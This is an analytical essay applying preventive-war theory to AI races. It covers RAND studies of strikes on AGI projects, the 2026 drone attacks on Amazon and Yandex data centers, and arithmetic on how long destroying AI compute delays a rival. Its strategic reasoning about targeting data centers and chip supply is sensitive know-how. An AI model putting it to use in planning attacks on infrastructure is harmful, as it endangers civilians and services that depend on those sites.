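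Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) links the strength of the preventive motive to the rate of decline, how far behind the state expects to fall, and how likely it thinks a future war is. His 2011 article adds that leaders are more likely to attack if they think the shift is permanent. In the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy cites research that treats this as the critical reason for appeasement. A fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one partly because it leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. It also matters whether leaders expect the rival to exploit its new strength, a question that Fearon's model settles by assumption.

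Some of the strongest reactions come when a rival is about to cross a threshold. The obvious example is acquiring nuclear weapons. Another was the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let Russia send far more force to East Asia and was part of the reason Japan decided to go to war with Russia in 1904.

Governments also have reasons not to strike. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. A leader who starts one suffers the political damage right away, whereas the harm from waiting may fall on a successor. Victory may not solve the problem either. One explanation of why Britain did not use force against Germany when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936 is that its leaders doubted military action would make them safer and feared it might leave behind an unstable political order. But Levy also cites psychological evidence that people take larger risks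 to avoid losses than to make gains, which would make a gamble more attractive to a government that sees itself in decline. He gives Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example.

Even 1914 is a doubtful case of preventive war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concluded that the preventive motive made them much more willing to risk a war, but that other causes were needed to produce one.

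A state may also consider attacking because peace has become too expensive. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that staying ready to devastate the Soviet Union at any moment, year after year, would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, the country would have to consider whether to start the war at the best moment. Eisenhower seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but doubted whether the country could afford it forever. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) similarly explains the Iraq War by the cost of the arming that peace required.

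### A strike that buys only time

In the two-period case, war is final. A preventive denial strike settles much less. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, it took no territory and imposed no terms. Levy names the main considerations for such a strike: how likely and how costly a response would be, whether a limited attack would really stop the jump in power, and how soon the adversary could rebuild. If it could do so within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to be worth the risk. These considerations fit into a simple rule. A limited strike makes sense only if

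chance of a useful delay × value of that delay > expected cost of the response.

A delay is useful if it gives the attacker time to do something, such as finish a project of its own, build defenses or negotiate. Suppose a government values a delay at 10 and sees a 60 percent chance of getting one, so the strike's expected benefit is 6. If it sees a 30 percent chance of a conventional reprisal, whose harm it puts at 10, the expected harm is 3 and the strike looks worthwhile. If it also sees a 1 percent chance of a nuclear reply, whose harm it puts at 1,000, the expected harm rises to 13 and the strike looks like a bad idea.

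Passing this test isn't enough, because the rule only compares striking with doing nothing. Levy mentioned covert action, arms buildups, alliances and economic renewal as other ways to forestall a decline, and any of them might work nearly as well at less risk. A strike may also discourage third countries from similar projects or encourage them to arm, and Levy noted that nobody had yet investigated when each happens.

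The two-period example illustrates how much less a delay is worth than a victory. If a war would inflict losses of 0.1 on each side, a year under the old balance of power instead of the new one is worth about 0.04 to A, and three years about 0.11. A would accept losses of up to 0.36 in a full war, but for a strike certain to delay the shift by one year, it should accept expected losses of no more than about 0.04 from the response. A limited strike is therefore attractive mostly to a government that expects a weak response or a long delay.

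### Guessing how far the rival has got

All of this assumes that A knows how strong B will become and when. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in military strength, not from economic growth that nobody chose. Their model predicts peace if the rival can see such a decision perfectly, because a state that knows a large investment would bring a preventive war doesn't invest.

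A state that might escape detection is tempted to build up its strength in secret and reveal it only when the work is done. Its adversary knows this, and may therefore strike without conclusive evidence that a secret program exists, even if the state turns out not to have one.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can invest in a nuclear weapons program and another that observes its progress imperfectly. Without an agreement, the observer waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. The outcome depends heavily on luck in when the program makes progress and when the observer finds out. In the model, weapons can take the observer by surprise, suspected progress can cause crises, and wars can begin by mistake. Bas and Coe report that the historical record fits the model, with a program's progress and the intelligence estimates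 of it explaining most of what happens between the two governments.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision to strike early can depend on the quality of the observer's spying. Suppose a rival's early-stage program has a 50 percent chance of ever reaching its final stage. A strike would certainly work at either stage, and the observer would lose 4 by striking and 10 if the rival finished the weapon. If the observer waits and has a 90 percent chance of noticing the final stage in time, its expected loss is 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10), or 2.3. That is less than the 4 it would lose by striking early, so it waits. If it has only a 10 percent chance of noticing, its expected loss from waiting is 4.7, so it strikes at once, even though there is a 50 percent chance that the program would have failed anyway.

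Bas and Coe concluded that better monitoring, or measures that slow a program down, may encourage proliferation. The calculation suggests one way monitoring could do this. An observer that trusts its spies leaves early-stage programs alone, which makes starting one safer. In an earlier version of the model, in Coe's dissertation, a state may also hold out against a deal because progress on its program would earn it a better one, and some states may invest in a program as much to get a deal as to get the weapon.

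### Preventive attack in a race for AGI

Several writers have applied this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's commitment problem to argue that there is a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war before one state develops superintelligence, though a war with that cause would be preventive, not pre-emptive.

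The most systematic treatment is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by RAND. Burdette and Demelash listed variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied them to three scenarios in which the pressure to act might lead to one. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but judged that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

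According to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the RAND version has four key variables, and each has a counterpart in the simpler models.

| Variable | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Nature of the expected shift in power | The fall from *p*_1 to *p*_2, and how fast it comes |
| Effectiveness of each preventive strategy | The chance of winning, or of a useful delay |
| Cost of each strategy | *c*_A, or the expected cost of the response |
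| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | How far the rival would exploit its strength |

An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AGI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. RAND also suggests making attacks less attractive by dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers so that no project depends on a few vulnerable sites.

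Clark concludes that explaining the power of advanced AI to political leaders could make war more likely, because leaders who don't believe in that power would see no reason for a preventive strike. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller similarly distinguishes what AGI can do from what decision-makers expect it to do, and argues that stability depends on their expectations. Kreps, in the same volume, sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. But Clark goes too far in saying that the future of conflict over AI likely comes down to whether leaders believe in its power. Two of the four variables concern whether an attack would work and how much it would hurt the attacker, and a leader could be convinced of AGI's importance and still think that bombing a nuclear power is a bad response.

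The working paper is about "preventive war". The later version has a new title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and its abstract refers to pressures for "preventive military action" and finds that preventive "attacks" are relatively more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The newer terms cover a raid on a single data center as well as a full war. However, both abstracts describe only the probability of *war* as low, and neither says that a limited strike is improbable. Citing the finding as evidence that data centers are safe from attack therefore stretches it. The finding is also a judgment based on scenarios, since there are no past AGI races from which to calculate a rate.

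The result about monopolies is the more surprising of the two, because most discussion of strikes on AI projects, including the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is about a rival trying to stop a bid for dominance. The two-period case suggests a reason for the result. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and if AGI has strengthened its forces, it may expect to win with less damage to itself. A state that is behind has to attack a rival that may already be stronger, over an advantage that nobody has seen yet. But a monopolist that felt secure enough might see little need to fight, so the result depends on the monopolist expecting its monopoly to matter and to end.

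*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary US president. They were first told that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether these claims were true, much as the observer in Bas and Coe's model has to judge a nuclear program.

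Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. How participants judged that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but undermine stability with China. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

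This is what the theory predicts, but it is modest evidence for the theory. Participants arrived with their own opinions, so people who believed in a first-mover advantage may have been more hawkish to begin with. An aggressive response also need not be violent. The key takeaways mention investment, looser energy regulation and unspecified action to counter China's progress, but not a military strike.

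### A closing window and a crisis

The participants in Two Moonshots had up to a year before the Chinese program was due to succeed. Preventive decisions are usually made like this, while the threat is still months or years away. The Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* describes the motive for such a war as fear of a conflict two or five years away.

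A government in a crisis may have days to act, or minutes if missiles are already in the air, and it can lose an enormous amount by waiting. In the strike-or-wait game, a government with exposed forces that is 90 percent sure of an attack expects to lose 3.4 more by waiting than by striking. A government watching a rival's program usually has time to check its intelligence. If the program has a 2 percent chance of finishing unexpectedly in any week, and the government would lose 10 if it did, then spending a week on better intelligence carries an expected loss of about 0.2. The government can use the time to negotiate, impose sanctions or find out that the program has stalled.

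A government considering a preventive strike may still have to decide quickly. If the best plan is to wait until the rival's capability seems imminent, as in Bas and Coe's model, the government might wait two years and then have a week to decide, on whatever evidence it has. A false report does the most harm in that week. But if the government lets the deadline pass, it will still have the same forces the next day, and its loss will be a weaker position in the future.

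The rival wants to avoid being attacked while it is still vulnerable, so it may hide its progress, hurry, or make concessions to buy time. Levy asked whether rising states also consider preempting the state that plans to attack them, and thought scholars had paid too little attention to the rising state's perspective. If the rival sees the other state preparing bombers to strike its data centers, the attack it fears is no longer years away. Whether it must then act within hours depends on whether losing those data centers would leave it unable to hit back.

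## Whether destroying AI compute removes the ability to retaliate

If an attack destroys all of a country's largest training clusters, the country's ability to retaliate depends partly on whether it still has the weights of its finished models and enough machines to run them.

### What still works the next day

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say that training a model can take more than 100,000 chips. Running the finished model takes about half as much power as a training facility uses. A country that loses only its training clusters can't finish its next model, but it can still run its current one at other sites, so its armed forces would probably notice no immediate difference.

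The law of war makes a similar distinction. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an attacker may target a data center only if the center contributes to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The armed forces must be using the center itself, or planning to. A center does not qualify merely because it once trained a model that soldiers now use.

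To stop deployed models, an attacker would have to destroy the machines that run them, and armed forces have reasons to spread these machines out. Just Security notes that armed forces often put computing close to the fighting or on the weapons themselves, because sending data to a distant site takes time. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, reports that the Pentagon designed its next cloud contract to extend AI into contested areas instead of concentrating it in a few fixed facilities.

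If a model's weights survived on a drive elsewhere, running them would not take many chips. A two-terabyte model would fit on 15 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, and a working copy might need 20. If an attack on a site with 100,000 such chips missed 1 percent of them, the remaining 1,000 could run 50 copies, each handling many requests at once. The country would still have enough capacity for a small staff of hackers or intelligence analysts.

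### Four ways to hit back

A missile submarine on patrol carries its own missiles, warheads and guidance computers. It needs an order from its government, but not a data center. The older nuclear powers built their forces decades before large training clusters existed, and those forces depend on crews, codes and radio links designed to work during an attack. Losing AI could matter if a government used it to interpret warnings or route orders, because the decision to retaliate might then come late. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That makes either country less likely to let the order itself depend on a model, but it doesn't keep AI out of their warning systems.

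Conventional missiles also carry their guidance with them. AI matters more for choosing targets. An opinion article, Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), credits AI with helping the United States carry out its first 900 strikes on Iran in 12 hours, a pace it describes as impossible with older planning methods. Some of the systems used for this kind of work run on commercial machines. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Amazon hosts Maven, an American targeting system, and Ukraine keeps its battlefield management system, Delta, on a public cloud. An army that lost such a system would find targets more slowly and miss more moving ones. But it could still retaliate against an air base or a port, because its planners have had the coordinates for years.

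A government can retaliate economically without AI, since it needs officials, customs posts and banks to stop exporting a mineral or seize a company's assets. The exception is when it retaliates by withholding AI itself. Balents reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, and that the order briefly took those models offline worldwide. A country with no machines left to run its models would lose this option.

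Cyber units have the most to lose from an attack on AI compute, because they can use AI for much of their work: finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them and moving through a network after breaking in. Destroying the training clusters would not interrupt this work. If the attacker also destroyed the machines running the models, the unit would have to fall back on its human hackers and any malicious code it had already hidden in the attacker's networks.

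### When a strike on compute would disarm

An attack on compute would be a disarming first strike only if three conditions held together:

- **Dependence:** without the compute, the victim can't retaliate, or can do only as much damage as the attacker will accept.
- **Exposure:** the attacker knows where the compute is, it is concentrated in a few places, and the victim can't replace it in time.
- **Timing:** the attacker can destroy the compute before the victim uses it to retaliate.

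To retaliate after a disarming strike, the victim has to replace its lost compute much sooner than it would to recover from a preventive strike. An attacker trying to delay a new model cares how many months the victim needs to rebuild a training cluster. To retaliate next week, the victim needs only enough machines to run the model it already has, and it could borrow these from a bank or a university.

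In 2026, destroying AI compute would not stop any nuclear power whose weapons survived from retaliating, because those weapons don't need the compute. The largest training clusters are fairly vulnerable to a strike, since they are too big to hide and too specialized to replace quickly. Deployed models are much less vulnerable. RUSI, a British defense think tank, points out that the big cloud companies don't publish client lists or reveal where they run each client's work, and that they can move this work between regions.

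Timing is hard to judge in the abstract because it depends on how many sites the attacker can hit at once and how much warning the victim gets. The attacks of 2026 provide some evidence about exposure and timing.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Besides causing a few days of banking trouble, the attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further harm. According to Just Security, the Emirati sites were still not working normally eleven days later.

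Amazon's cloud company, AWS, divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that are supposed to keep working if another group fails. According to Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, a second zone in Bahrain went down in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, Markovic reports, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had moved by then. They restored backups in other regions or copied data they could still reach, according to AWS statements in Haranas (2026), *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

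These attacks therefore put some machines out of use for at least six months. It is less clear whether they weakened anyone's armed forces. The American military used Anthropic's model Claude through AWS for some intelligence work, but Kahn reported that nobody had established whether the attacks affected any military computing. Just Security found no public information that the attacks had affected American, Israeli, Emirati or Bahraini forces. It also noted that American rules normally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises.

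A military might not admit to losing important computing, but the United States plainly kept its ability to fight. In July, Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported a tenth consecutive day of direct clashes between American and Iranian forces. Iran also kept its ability to fight. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* reports that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11. Iran was still attacking targets in the Gulf four months later.

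RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the Amazon sites, so Iran could have had little confidence that hitting them would weaken either. A government planning to disarm its enemy would need to know much more about its targets, because the enemy would retaliate with whatever the attacker had failed to find.

### Data centers in Ukraine and Russia

In September 2026 Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers, with mixed results. An attack on September 25 damaged a Datagroup center in Kyiv, but the company said all its services kept running from backup sites. A Cosmonova center hit the next day had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes both attacks. Russia's Defense Ministry said strikes on two other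 companies' centers had disrupted internet service for Ukrainian soldiers, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026).

By October 8 Russian forces had damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Ukraine could still retaliate. That same night, its drones set fire to Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. They disabled part of another in the Kaluga region on October 9 and forced a third, near Vladimir, offline on October 11. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports serious damage at all three.

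Yandex has five data centers in Russia. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that Yandex moved work from its Sasovo data center to the others after the first attack, but its network connectivity still fell to about 70 percent of normal. Over the following days the attacks disrupted taxis, food delivery, maps, email, banking and some government agencies.

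Yandex's search, maps, taxi and email services began to return on October 11, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). By October 29 the main functions of every service were working again, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).

Yandex recovered about 97 percent of its cloud customers' data after drone strikes and permanently lost the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing. Backed-up model weights would survive in the same way.

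These attacks are also the closest real case to a country losing its training clusters. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company used to train neural networks. The Council on Foreign Relations says all three were in the data centers that Ukraine struck, and expects the attacks to set back Russian AI because the machines use American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace. But the reported disruption affected civilian services and government agencies, not the missile and drone units that Russia uses to attack Ukraine. Only President Zelensky claimed that the attacks had weakened an offensive tool, suggesting that they had reduced bot activity on social media, and others soon disputed this.

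If Russia had needed these computers to retaliate, it would have had three days after the first attack to use the ones near Vladimir. To disarm Russia, an attacker would have had to hit all of the sites at nearly the same time, as the Soviet bombers in RAND's studies were supposed to do.

### What the attackers wanted

None of these attacks is known to have been an attempt to delay a rival's AI. The motives were mostly retaliation for an earlier attack or coercion, which means inflicting or threatening harm to make an opponent change what it is doing. An attack can be both, since a government that retaliates usually also hopes to discourage further attacks.

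Ukraine's attacks on Yandex are the clearest case of retaliation. Zelensky did not claim responsibility, but said "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). Ukraine had already spent months attacking the infrastructure of large Russian businesses, so it may also have wanted to hurt the economy, and the damage to Russian AI looks like a side effect.

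Iran's March attacks were part of its retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing, but RUSI also sees them as an attempt to harm the Gulf states and their American partners. Iran later made its coercive aim explicit. After claiming another attack on an Amazon center in Bahrain, its Revolutionary Guard said it had warned that it would target American technology companies if assassinations continued, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. The Georgia Tech article offers a simpler explanation, that Iran may have hit these buildings because they were large, fragile and poorly defended.

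Russia's stated motive comes closest to disarming. Its Defense Ministry said the attacks were meant to cut off communications that Ukrainian troops used, and a military analyst quoted in Sputnik's *Russia's Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine's Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026) said they would undermine Ukraine's control of drones and its cyber operations. Sputnik is Russian state media, so this is evidence of what Russia wanted people to believe. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, assessed instead that Russia was trying to weaken Ukraine's economy after setbacks on the battlefield. If Russia did hope to stop Ukraine from hitting back at long range, the fires at Yandex show that it failed.

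### A state whose cyber offence runs on AI

A disarming strike on compute would work best against a country that has no missiles able to reach its attacker and relies on AI for most of its hacking. Its agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, find flaws in the systems of foreign banks and power grids and use them to break in, while a few dozen people supervise. Destroying the machines that run these agents might quickly remove most of the country's ability to retaliate.

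In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Because Claude was running on an American company's service, bombing every data center in China would not have stopped the campaign, but Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts.

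A government that didn't want to depend on a foreign company could run a model on its own machines, but that would again give an attacker a physical target. It could also rent machines in third countries under false names, or keep a few racks in an ordinary office building. Fifty copies of a good model might be enough for damaging retaliation if the agents had broken into important networks before the war. Malicious code already inside a power company's network may start working on a short command, without any AI.

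The attacker would also have to be quick. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a drone can take hours to reach a distant target. Breaking into a well-defended network usually takes longer, but using existing access may take minutes. A government with such access and good warning could therefore launch its cyberattack while the missiles were still in the air.

A country that could not retaliate after losing its AI compute would have the same reason to strike early as a country with exposed bombers. No country is publicly known to be in this position in 2026. The United States, China and Russia could still retaliate with nuclear weapons if they lost every AI agent they have. A smaller country that relied on hacking to deter its neighbors would be more exposed, although the threat might not frighten them much.

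### The strike-or-wait game with compute as the target

The earlier strike-or-wait game can show how much dependence on AI would make a crisis unstable. In that game, a first strike removed 80 percent of the other side's ability to do harm when both sides' forces were exposed, and 10 percent when they were secure.

Call this share *s*, and let *L* be the loss from an attack by the other side at full strength. If both strike at once, each removes only half as much, *s*/2. When the other side strikes with probability *q*, a government's expected losses are

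- *qL* if it waits,
- (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*L* + *q*(1 − *s*/2)*L* if it strikes.

Striking has the smaller expected loss when

*q* > (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*/2).

The size of the war, *L*, cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the share of the retaliation that a first strike would prevent. The shares for compute below are invented.

| What the first strike destroys | Share of the reply removed | Striking is better if the chance of being attacked exceeds |
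|---|---|---|
| Exposed bombers and missiles | 80% | 33% |
| Secure bombers and missiles | 10% | 95% |
| A nuclear power's training clusters | 2% | 99% |
| Compute that half of the reply depends on | 50% | 67% |
| Compute that nearly all of the reply depends on | 95% | 10% |

If the targets are training clusters, a government should wait unless it is almost certain that the other side will attack. Even then, striking first reduces its loss by only 1 percent, so fear of attack gives neither side much reason to hit the other's clusters. The last two rows show how this would change if countries came to rely on AI to retaliate and kept the machines in a few places that an enemy could find.

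The victim may also choose not to retaliate with all its forces. Syria still had its army and missiles after Israel bombed its suspected nuclear reactor in 2007, but it did not hit back. An attacker that expects such restraint may think a strike on compute is low-risk, and it may be right. But unlike a disarmed country, the victim could still decide to retaliate later.

A preventive motive can also make striking better than waiting, even if the strike removes none of the rival's ability to retaliate. Suppose that delaying the rival's AI is worth *g* to the attacker, whatever the rival was planning. Striking then brings a net loss of *L* − *g*, so it is better than waiting when *q* > 1 − *g*/*L*. If *L* is 10 and *g* is 3, the threshold is 70 percent. A government that already expects a war expects to face the rival's weapons either way, so it gains the delay by striking. If *g* is greater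 than *L*, striking is better even when the government is sure that the rival would never have attacked.

A government that sees a neighbor loading bombs for a raid on its data centers can have a strong reason to strike first, even though its ability to retaliate is safe. It might save the data centers by destroying the neighbor's aircraft on the ground. Bombing the neighbor's data centers would not protect its own, because the aircraft would still come.

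## How much delay a strike on compute buys

A state that bombs a neighbor's data centers to hold back its AI is trying to gain time. Under the rule for a limited strike, the delay must be worth more to the attacker than the harm it expects from the response, so the attacker needs a rough estimate of how long the delay will last. The number of buildings destroyed is a poor guide, because the victim may still be receiving new chips every week.

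### Eight months or twenty

Suppose that a country's AI computing capacity doubles every 10 months and that a strike destroys 75 percent of it. If the surviving quarter grows at the old rate, it has to double twice to reach the level before the strike, which takes 20 months. If instead the chip factories deliver as much as they would have without the strike, the country would receive as much new capacity in 10 months as it had before the strike. It needs only three quarters of that to make up its loss, which takes about 8 months.

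In general, if a strike destroys a share *s* of a capacity that was doubling every *T* months, the country returns to its old level after

- *T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*)) months if growth restarts from what survived,
- *T* × log₂(1 + *s*) months if new chips keep arriving on the old schedule.

Here log₂ counts the doublings. If growth restarts from the surviving chips, the recovery time rises without limit as the strike gets closer to destroying everything. If new chips keep arriving, recovery takes at most one doubling time, so a country that lost every chip would be back at its old level in 10 months.

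The 20-month answer assumes that growth restarts from the surviving quarter of data centers, which would happen only if deliveries of new chips also fell by 75 percent. That is an odd assumption, because destroying data centers, which don't make chips, does not by itself reduce deliveries. Deliveries could fall that far if the attacker also hit the chip supply, or if the country was buying new machines with revenue from the old ones. The 8-month answer may be too low, because it assumes that the new chips will have buildings and power and that investors will keep paying for them. It may also be too high, because it assumes that the country orders no extra chips to replace the ones it lost.

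### A measured growth rate

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. In 2023, it grew about sixfold. The estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, covers only new chips. If sales keep growing steadily, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate, because most of it will be new. At 2.5-fold a year, the last two years of sales make up 84 percent of all the capacity ever sold.

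With a doubling time of 9 months, the 20 months in the first example become 18, and the 8 months become about 7.

| Share of capacity destroyed | Months to recover if deliveries fall by the same share | Months to recover if deliveries continue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 5.3 |
| 75% | 18 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 30 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 60 | 8.9 |

The attacker's uncertainty about deliveries matters far more than its uncertainty about damage. The last column changes by less than two months between 75 and 99 percent destruction. The growth rate is for the whole world, and a country that can't buy the best chips because of export controls may add compute more slowly and take longer to recover.

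Some chips would survive a strike on working data centers because they hadn't been installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's widely used H100s. If chips take three months to install, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, in transit or on unfinished sites.

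### Why the date of the strike matters

The attacker fears some future model and wants to know how much later the rival will be able to train it, rather than how long the rival will take to regain its old capacity. If the model requires *M* times the rival's capacity before the strike, and deliveries continue, the strike delays it by *T* × log₂(1 + *s*/*M*) months.

If a strike destroys 75 percent of a rival's compute and capacity doubles every 9 months, the delay is 7.3 months for a model the rival could already have trained. The delay falls to 4.1 months for a model that needs twice the old capacity, 2.2 months for four times, and just over a month for eight times. It shrinks because the strike removes a fixed number of chips, which is a smaller share of the total as capacity grows.

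In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts attacks on American AI as successful if they cause a delay of at least six months. If a model is ready to train, a single strike has to destroy about 59 percent of the country's capacity to cause that delay. If the model needs more than 1.7 times the present capacity, no single strike on data centers can delay it by six months, even if it destroys all of them. A country growing this fast would reach 1.7 times its present capacity in about seven months. A strike that leaves the chip supply alone therefore has to come no earlier than about seven months before training could begin, and before the finished weights can be moved off-site.

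Cutting off new chips has the opposite pattern. The table compares a strike on data centers with a lasting 90 percent cut in deliveries.

| What the attacker does | Delay to a model the rival could train now | Delay to a model needing four times the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 75% of capacity | 7 months | 2 months |
| Cuts deliveries by 90% | None | 27 months |
| Does both | 28 months | 29 months |

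The larger delays depend on the cut lasting for years. An attacker could get the same effect by repeatedly destroying 90 percent of the rival's newly installed compute, but it would then be fighting a war rather than carrying out a limited strike. Attacking chip production may also mean attacking a third country, and perhaps the factories that supply the attacker.

A loss of chip supply does the most damage years before a rival builds a dangerous model, but at that point the attacker has little evidence that the model is coming. If the attacker waits until months before, the evidence may be good, but the rival already owns most of the machines it needs.

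### Capacity that the attacker doesn't destroy

Suppose that a country has 100 units of computing capacity in data centers its rival knows about and 25 more in hidden ones. A strike that destroys 75 percent of the known capacity leaves the country with 50 of its 125 units. Even if growth has to restart from what survives, the country returns to its old level in about 12 months. Without the hidden data centers, it would have kept 25 of 100 units and needed 18 months, which is probably the delay the attacker would still expect.

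The victim can also give its main project a larger share of what remains. If the project used 20 percent of the country's computing capacity and the strike destroyed 75 percent of the total, the government could restore the project's former capacity by giving it 80 percent of the surviving machines, and other users would bear the whole loss. There is room for such a shift, since Epoch AI finds that companies devoted to frontier AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use only a small fraction of the world's AI computing power. But scattered machines of different types are hard to combine into one training run, so the project would recover less capacity than in this example.

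Saved weights also shorten the delay. Suppose an attacker interrupts a 90-day training run on day 45. If the developer still has a copy of the weights from day 44 and a quarter of its chips, the remaining 46 days of work take 184 days, and the model arrives about four and a half months late. With the same chips but no copy, the developer has to start again, and the model arrives more than ten months late.

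Engineers usually work away from the data center, so they are likely to survive too, and they may find ways to train the same model with less compute. Consider the case where a quarter of the compute survives and growth restarts from there. If better methods halve the compute required every 12 months, the delay falls from 18 months to about 10. The actual delay may be longer, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the strike has destroyed most of them.

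The victim's effort to rebuild is the most difficult part to estimate. Private investors may not want to pay for buildings that a foreign air force has shown it can hit. If their caution made capacity take twice as long to double, recovering from the surviving quarter would take three years instead of 18 months. A frightened government might instead pay for everything itself. Delaney thinks the United States might continue training in hardened underground sites or spread it over many places, but notes that this would take a lot of time and money, which could let China catch up.

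### Whose clock counts

A delay helps an attacker only if the attacker can use the time. A state that is 12 months behind its rival and delays it by 7 months is still 5 months behind. But if the state needs 6 months to finish a defense against the rival's AI, the same delay could be decisive.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If a trailing country destroyed 75 percent of such a leader's capacity, the leader would still have two and a half times as much as its rival. If both countries kept receiving chips on their old schedules and capacity doubled every 9 months, the leader's advantage would recover to nearly sixfold after 7 months and about eightfold after 18.

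This assumes that the leader doesn't retaliate in kind. If it destroys 75 percent of the attacker's capacity in return, it immediately regains its tenfold advantage, and both countries have lost time. The strike has then failed if the attacker wanted to catch up, but the result may be acceptable if the attacker wanted everyone to slow down because it thinks nobody can control a superintelligence.

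Delaney points out that if a trailing state can keep stealing the leader's weights, it may never fall far behind and would not need to attack. But stolen weights are less useful to a country with few chips to run them on.

### How much of a country's compute can an attacker reach?

The arithmetic so far takes the share of compute destroyed as given. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could destroy a large share of the other's compute, arguing that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

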